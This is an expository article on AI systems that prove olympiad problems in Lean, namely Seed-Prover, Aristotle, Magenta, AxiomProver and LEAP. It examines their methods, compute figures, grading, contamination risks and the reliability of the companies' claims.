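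The English version of ByteDance Seed's (2025) announcement says that Seed-Prover "only found the correct construction" during the contest. vEnhance (2025), a coordinator that year, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that a marking scheme sets the points for typical partial results before an IMO. ByteDance reports no other progress on the problem by the deadline, so the two points were evidently for the construction. Only human graders could award them, since Lean gives no partial credit.

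ByteDance says it confirmed the score with the IMO before publishing. Its announcement, unlike Google DeepMind's, does not quote anyone from the IMO. The announcement came four days after the closing ceremony, although according to Myers, the coordinators' general view was that companies should wait at least a week.

The late proof is mathematically valid, since it passes Lean, but it is weaker evidence of performance under contest conditions because OpenAI's proofs were online before ByteDance announced it and nobody outside the company observed the search. Nothing in the paper suggests that Seed-Prover used OpenAI's proofs.

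### Results on older problems, and the missing compute figures

Luoxin Chen and colleagues also tested Seed-Prover on 155 past IMO problems, and it proved 121 of them, or 78%. Grouped by difficulty within each exam paper, it proved 47 of 55 easy problems, 47 of 56 medium ones and 27 of 44 hard ones. In the breakdown by subject, which omits one problem, it proved 72 of 85 in algebra, 42 of 55 in number theory and 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

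The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Combinatorics makes up 9% of this collection, compared with about 30% of the past IMO problems used to test AlphaProof. If the three subjects had equal weight, Seed-Prover's rate would be about 70%, though the combinatorics part of that estimate is based on only 14 problems. On CombiBench, a separate collection of combinatorics problems, Seed-Prover proved 30 of 100.

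Luoxin Chen and colleagues conclude that the 2025 result reflects consistent ability across all years. The older problems are weak evidence for this, because their solutions had been public for years and the model may have seen some of them in training.

The paper describes the effort spent on a search in attempts, revisions and days. It does not report the number of chips run in parallel, the size of the model or the compute used in training. Five months later, ByteDance reported that the medium setting used about 18 H20-days per problem on PutnamBench (an H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day). There is still no such figure for the heavy setting, which produced three of the four Lean proofs.

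### Seed-Prover 1.5

That figure comes from *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the successor that ByteDance released in December 2025. The new model submits one lemma at a time to Lean, instead of writing a whole proof first, and keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts. It can also search Mathlib or run Python code between steps. Each attempt can include up to 28 such tool calls.

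ByteDance started from the earlier model, used synthetic examples to teach it how to use the tools, and then applied reinforcement learning. The team removed training problems that were already easy for the model or that it could not prove. During this training, the success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

The search changed even more. In place of thousands of conjectures, Seed-Prover 1.5 starts with a plan:

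1. A language model writes a natural-language proof.
2. A second model, the sketch model, turns this into a Lean outline whose lemmas still lack proofs.
3. The Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system repeats the process on that lemma. If a lemma turns out to be false, the sketch model revises the outline.

ByteDance trained the sketch model to produce at least three lemmas and to avoid false ones. A language model also judged whether the lemmas were easier than the original problem. This approach depends on language models being able to write sound proofs in prose, as the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models had done in July.

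Seed-Prover 1.5 proved Problems 1 to 5 of IMO 2025 within 16.5 hours, with Seed-Geometry again handling the geometry. Problem 5 took one hour, Problem 3 took five, Problem 4 took eight and Problem 1 took the full 16.5. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) equates this with 35 points, but the IMO did not grade these proofs. In Zheng's thread *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours* (2025), Myers pointed out that three of the five problems each took longer than contestants have for a whole exam paper. Myers also saw the time taken on Problem 1 as a sign that some kinds of combinatorics are hard to do in Lean, at least for AI systems.

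Jiangjie Chen and colleagues report using about 20 H20-days of compute per IMO problem, similar to the old system's medium setting. If Problem 1 used that amount, an average of about 29 chips ran in parallel. The gain in efficiency is clearer on PutnamBench, where the new system solved 580 of 660 problems with about 10 H20-days per problem, while the old one solved 331 with 18 H20-days per problem. The new Lean prover alone, without the natural-language proof or the outline, solved 359 with about 0.4 GPU-days per problem.

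The paper says IMO 2025 offered "no chances of data leakage" but gives no evidence. By December, solutions to all five problems had been public for months, including ByteDance's own Lean proofs. The general model behind the new natural-language prover probably predates the contest, since ByteDance used a model of the same generation there. But ByteDance then trained it further, and the paper gives no cut-off date for the later training data. Its account of the IMO run also doesn't explain who filled in the answer slots, and the answers were public by then. The model isn't open, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

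The December 2025 Putnam contest is a better test because its problems were only days old. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 in Lean within nine hours, using at most 40 H20-days of compute per problem and no `native_decide`.

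## Harmonic's Aristotle at IMO 2025, and the formal results of IMO 2026

Harmonic announced on 28 July 2025 that Aristotle had solved Problems 1 to 5 of that year's IMO. In *Aristotle*, Achim, Best and colleagues (2025) describe a system with three parts. The first searches for Lean proofs step by step, much as AlphaProof does. The second writes a proof in prose and splits it into lemmas for the search to prove. The third is a geometry solver.

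### Searching a graph of proof states

The search starts from Lean code in which some proofs are still marked `sorry`, and it tries to fill every gap. A language model proposes moves and estimates how promising each proof state is. In the contest version, this model had more than 200 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as AlphaProof's network.

Before each move, the model writes a hidden chain of reasoning of variable length, then one or more tactics, usually with comments in ordinary language. The hidden reasoning isn't available at later steps, so the comments are the only record of earlier ideas. Harmonic had to require these comments early in training, but the model later kept writing them because they helped it find proofs.

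Different sequences of tactics can lead to the same proof state, as when two hypotheses are simplified in either order. Aristotle merges states whose goals, hypotheses and variable names all match, which turns the search tree into a graph. Progress on a state then counts for every route that leads to it. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, Aristotle works on the hardest part first, as AlphaProof does.

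At any state with a single goal, the search can also try to prove the goal's negation. If it succeeds, the goal is false and the search can abandon it. This is also useful outside contests. When Harmonic gave Aristotle exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, it found counterexamples to four that were false as written and proved all the others.

Aristotle's training, unlike AlphaProof's, also uses failures. The model learns from successful proofs which moves to propose, but it learns to judge states partly from nearby states that it disproved or could not prove after a lot of effort.

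### From a draft in prose to a list of lemmas

The search can prove many olympiad problems alone, but it does better when it has useful lemmas to work with. A second loop supplies them:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It rewrites the proof as a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean reports any errors in the translations, and the model corrects them.

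The search then tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model gets its lemmas back, each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones and writes new ones. The prompt gives it two possible explanations for the failure to consider: the strategy may be wrong, or the lemmas may still be too large for the search to prove directly.

Achim and colleagues acknowledge that the informal proofs typically have gaps and that some lemmas are mistranslated. These errors waste effort but can't produce a false result, because Lean has to accept the final proof. Only the translation of the contest problem has to be correct, and people wrote it. For the contest, Harmonic ran many copies of the loop in parallel and repeated the revision step several times.

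### Training on failed attempts

Like AlphaProof with its TTRL, Aristotle updates its model while working on a problem. It attempts the problem itself and the lemmas from its second loop, rather than practising on variants as AlphaProof does. If the problem remains unsolved, it retrains on the search records from those attempts and tries again with the updated model.

A lemma from one draft can therefore help with a different draft of the same proof. Achim and colleagues also found the method valuable for problems with unfamiliar definitions, for which Mathlib has only basic lemmas. The model has to work out how to combine these lemmas, and retraining lets it reuse the combinations it found earlier.

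Before the IMO, this test-time training enabled the model to solve difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. Harmonic doesn't report how many, so the gain can't be compared with TTRL's.

### Yuclid

The geometry solver follows the approach of AlphaGeometry. Its deduction engine, Yuclid, is a C++ program that Harmonic has released as open source. It is up to 500 times faster than the engine of the first AlphaGeometry.

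Yuclid gets much of its speed from first searching for every rule whose conditions and conclusion hold numerically in the diagram, and only then trying to derive them. It also saves partly finished calculations and resumes them when a new fact becomes available. On a standard set of 30 olympiad problems, given ready-made diagrams, it solved 17 and ran out of deductions on the other 13 in about 0.4 seconds on one processor core.

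Yuclid can also reason about squared lengths, which the first AlphaGeometry could not. This lets it use the following fact about perpendicular lines:

```
AB ⟂ CD   exactly when   AC² + BD² = AD² + BC²
```

If A and D are the same point, this is Pythagoras' theorem. Harmonic also added the law of sines as an option, but left it off by default because with it the program solved only one more of the 30 problems and ran about ten times slower.

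### The result, and who checked it

Aristotle proved Problems 1 to 5 but not Problem 6. Harmonic's team translated all the statements by hand. When a problem asked for an answer, a language model with access to mathematical software first proposed candidates. In Meiburg's thread, Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, explained that the Lean prover received only the final answer from this system, not its reasoning.

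Harmonic itself calculated the gold-medal score it claims for these five solutions. Neither the technical report nor the company's two announcements, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* and *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, name an outside grader. ByteDance, by contrast, reported a score that it had confirmed with the IMO.

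It is also unclear how Harmonic checked the geometry proof. Achim and colleagues write that they solve geometry outside Lean but still require "machine-verified solutions", and they don't name the checker. In their reference list, they describe the public repository as containing Lean proofs of Problems 1 to 5, which would include the geometry problem, Problem 2. If Problem 2 has only a Yuclid-style proof that relies on a diagram, it would be an informal solution under Myers's strict definition, like AlphaGeometry's in 2024.

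Harmonic gave no running time or compute figure in the report or either announcement. The mathematician Emily Riehl asked in the thread how long the answer system and the prover had each taken. Achim posted there again a week later, but didn't answer. The report mentions the effects of test-time training "during the IMO", which suggests that at least part of the run took place then, but it gives no dates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Aristotle finished before other companies' solutions became public.

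### The proofs themselves

Problem 4 is about a sequence of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. A proper divisor of a number is any divisor except the number itself. Every term must have at least three proper divisors, and the task is to find all possible first terms.

In one of its informal drafts, Aristotle wrote that if a term is smaller than the one before, the sequence "becomes strictly decreasing", and that this is possible only if the sequence eventually becomes constant. This is muddled, since a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant. The more serious gap is that one decrease doesn't by itself imply another.

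The missing argument is short. The three largest proper divisors of N are N divided by its three smallest divisors above 1. If N is a multiple of 6, they add up to at least N/2 + N/3 + N/6 = N, so the sequence does not fall. If N is not a multiple of 6, they add up to at most N/2 + N/4 + N/5 = 0.95N, so the sequence falls. To show that it keeps falling, one must show that the next term isn't a multiple of 6 either. This is clear for odd N, because three odd divisors have an odd sum. Even numbers that aren't multiples of 3 need a short check of cases. The sequence would then fall forever, which is impossible for positive integers.

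A human reader could easily miss such a gap, especially because the draft's conclusion is nearly right. Lean doesn't accept a proof of "decreases at this step" as a proof of "decreases at every later step". Aristotle kept the draft's main ideas and repaired the argument while formalizing it. The comments in the finished code follow the corrected argument, so they also provide a sound explanation in prose.

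Aristotle's proof of Problem 1, about sunny lines, uses permutations that leave no element in its original place. This avoids the usual argument about the triangle's boundary, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to formalize in Lean.

For Problems 3 and 5, Aristotle introduced definitions that the problems don't suggest. In Problem 3, which concerns functions on the positive integers, it defined the set of primes p for which f(p) > 1 and used it in several lemmas. For one lemma in Problem 5, it first found a proof using calculus, then replaced it with a more direct one using an algebraic tactic.

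### Did the proofs need human checking?

Harmonic announced that the proofs "did not require human checking since they were formally verified", down to "foundational axioms". The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) quotes Achim's guarantee of "no hallucinations" in the areas that Aristotle supports. Even with a perfect Lean proof, a person must still check the formal statement and the answer, and the proofs that Harmonic released in July needed more checking than that.

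The Lean proof of Problem 3 and both published proofs of Problem 4 used `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler. According to Meiburg, who contributed to Aristotle, the tactic appears once in the proof of Problem 3, four times in the first proof of Problem 4 and eleven times in the second. Most of these uses establish very simple facts, such as that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. The kernel could not evaluate the Mathlib functions involved, so in most cases an ordinary tactic could not have directly replaced it.

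Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed every use by hand and thought they were correct. But two of them trigger an error when the code runs and depend on the default value that Lean then supplies, which Morrison called "not reassuring". The cause was apparently the formal statement of Problem 4, which reads entries from a list without first checking that they exist. Myers argued that a proof needing such review is an informal solution. By that standard, Harmonic had formally verified only two of its four non-geometry solutions.

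Achim replied that `native_decide` is too useful to give up and that Harmonic rarely finds errors in it. He added that the company could turn it off with little loss of performance. The facts are simple enough that the mathematics is not in serious doubt. But somebody had to read the proofs to establish that, so the claim that they required no human checking was wrong.

Bhavik Mehta, another Lean user, found that the repository's standard build command did not check the solutions, and that the separate statement files did not match the theorems in the solution files. Martin Dvořák reported that everything compiled on his computer. Checking the result therefore means compiling the solution files directly, listing the axioms and reading the theorem that each file actually proves.

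The proofs are long. Justin Asher counted 96,000 characters for Problem 1 and 98,000 for Problem 5, while the longest human-written IMO solution in the Mathlib archive had 47,000. One line he quoted repeats almost the same expression six times. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Myers, who wrote the longest archive proofs, had shortened them during review and moved generally useful lemmas into Mathlib. Myers found the new proofs "a lot more readable" than AlphaProof's and expected that an AI could shorten a finished proof much more easily than it could find one.

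### Magenta at IMO 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July (Australian Maths Trust, 2026). Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) report formally verified solutions to all six problems in *MAGENTA*. Their system translates each problem from English into Lean itself, a task that people did for AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle.

Magenta divides the work between several existing models, with no further training:

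1. A reasoner solves the problem in prose and, where the problem asks for one, gives an answer.
2. A formalizer turns the problem and that answer into a Lean statement.
3. A judge compares the statement with the original problem and rejects it if they differ.
4. A prover writes the Lean proof, using the prose solution as a plan.
5. If the proof fails, the judge decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault, and returns the problem to the reasoner or the prover.

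One example comes from AIME 2026, an American contest with numerical answers. The problem is to count the ways of rearranging six objects that restore the original order after six repetitions. The reasoner misread six repetitions as seven and answered 1. When the proof failed, the judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the reasoner's second attempt gave the correct answer, 396.

The final check rejects any proof that uses `native_decide` or changes the agreed statement, so it is stricter than the one used for Harmonic's July release. The weak point is the judge in the third step, because it is a language model and can make mistakes. Leang and colleagues tested the judge's effect in a smaller experiment on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. With the judge, the system returned 19 verified proofs, all with the correct answer. Without it, the system returned 11, five of which had the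 wrong answer. Three of these proved an easier substitute for the problem, one left out an essential part, and one mistranslated the geometry.

On AIME, a wrong numerical answer reveals a bad translation. Three of the six problems at IMO 2026 ask only for a proof and so lack this check, which means the experiment is weaker evidence of how reliable the judge was on those problems.

Leang and colleagues emphasise that the reasoner, K2-Horizon-7B, has only 7 billion parameters, and call it the smallest reported reasoner to solve all six problems. But the prover has 119 billion parameters, and for the IMO, a 375-billion-parameter model from the same family as the reasoner also checked whether the prose solution matched the Lean proof and sent back feedback. Because the reasoner had help from these much larger models, the result doesn't show what a 7-billion-parameter system can do alone.

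Without feedback, the system verified only one of the six problems in 8 to 16 independent attempts at each, but with feedback it verified all six after an average of 5.7 rounds of correction. Leang and colleagues measure effort in rounds and tokens and give no running time in hours.

Leang and colleagues had the prose solutions graded by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and independently by a former IMO medallist. Codex scored them against the official marking scheme with the help of published solutions. Leang and colleagues describe both procedures but do not report the marks, and IMO coordinators were not involved. The published solutions included some by Kimi K3, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so correct answers were available by the time of grading. To test for leaked answers, the team reworded problems from AIME 2026, but not those from the IMO.

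A live contest avoids this problem. AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, also translates problems into Lean itself, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). At the Putnam contest in December 2025, an official proctor gave the company each part of the exam after that part had begun. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems during the exam and the other four later.

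A general model working only in prose can do nearly as well as Magenta on contests with numerical answers. Leang and colleagues tested Magenta on 93 problems from such contests, and it solved all of them with each of four reasoners. Claude Opus 5 got 92 right with one attempt per problem and no Lean. The small K2 model got only 69 right alone, so it gained far more from verification. These contests check only the final answer, while the IMO also requires a proof.

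### Is mathematics or Lean the harder part?

Kung and colleagues argue that writing valid Lean, rather than mathematical reasoning, is now the main obstacle for general models. Their benchmark contains 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. Human experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose solutions 55.2% on the basic set and 17.6% on the advanced set. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 20% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones in Lean, even with 128 attempts per problem.

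These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from two different models, and 55.2% of 30 is not a whole number of problems, so the prose score must include partial credit or average several runs. The older model scored 17.6%, so it could not solve most of the advanced problems in prose either.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it uses the same model throughout. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct prose proofs to translate into Lean, and it solved no more problems than it had without them. If finding the mathematical idea had been the main difficulty, the proofs should have helped a great deal.

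Most of the difficulty disappears when the model can work in stages. LEAP, the system that Kung and colleagues built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, first tries to prove a theorem directly and revises the code when Lean reports errors. If this fails, it writes an outline that proves the theorem from simpler lemmas. A reviewing model rejects outlines whose lemmas are no easier than the original problem. LEAP stores the lemmas in a shared graph, so a proof found for one outline is available to all the others. Gemini receives no extra training in Lean.

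| System | Basic set (30 problems) | Advanced set (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a correct proof, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 |
| Aristotle, two runs | 23 | 6 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 22 | 12 |
| LEAP, two runs | 25 | 17 |

LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem, including the advanced ones. Of the 18 problems it failed to solve, 12 were in geometry, where Lean still lacks much of what a solver needs, and six were in advanced combinatorics. LEAP may have failed on those six because the mathematics is hard or because combinatorial proofs are hard to write in Lean.
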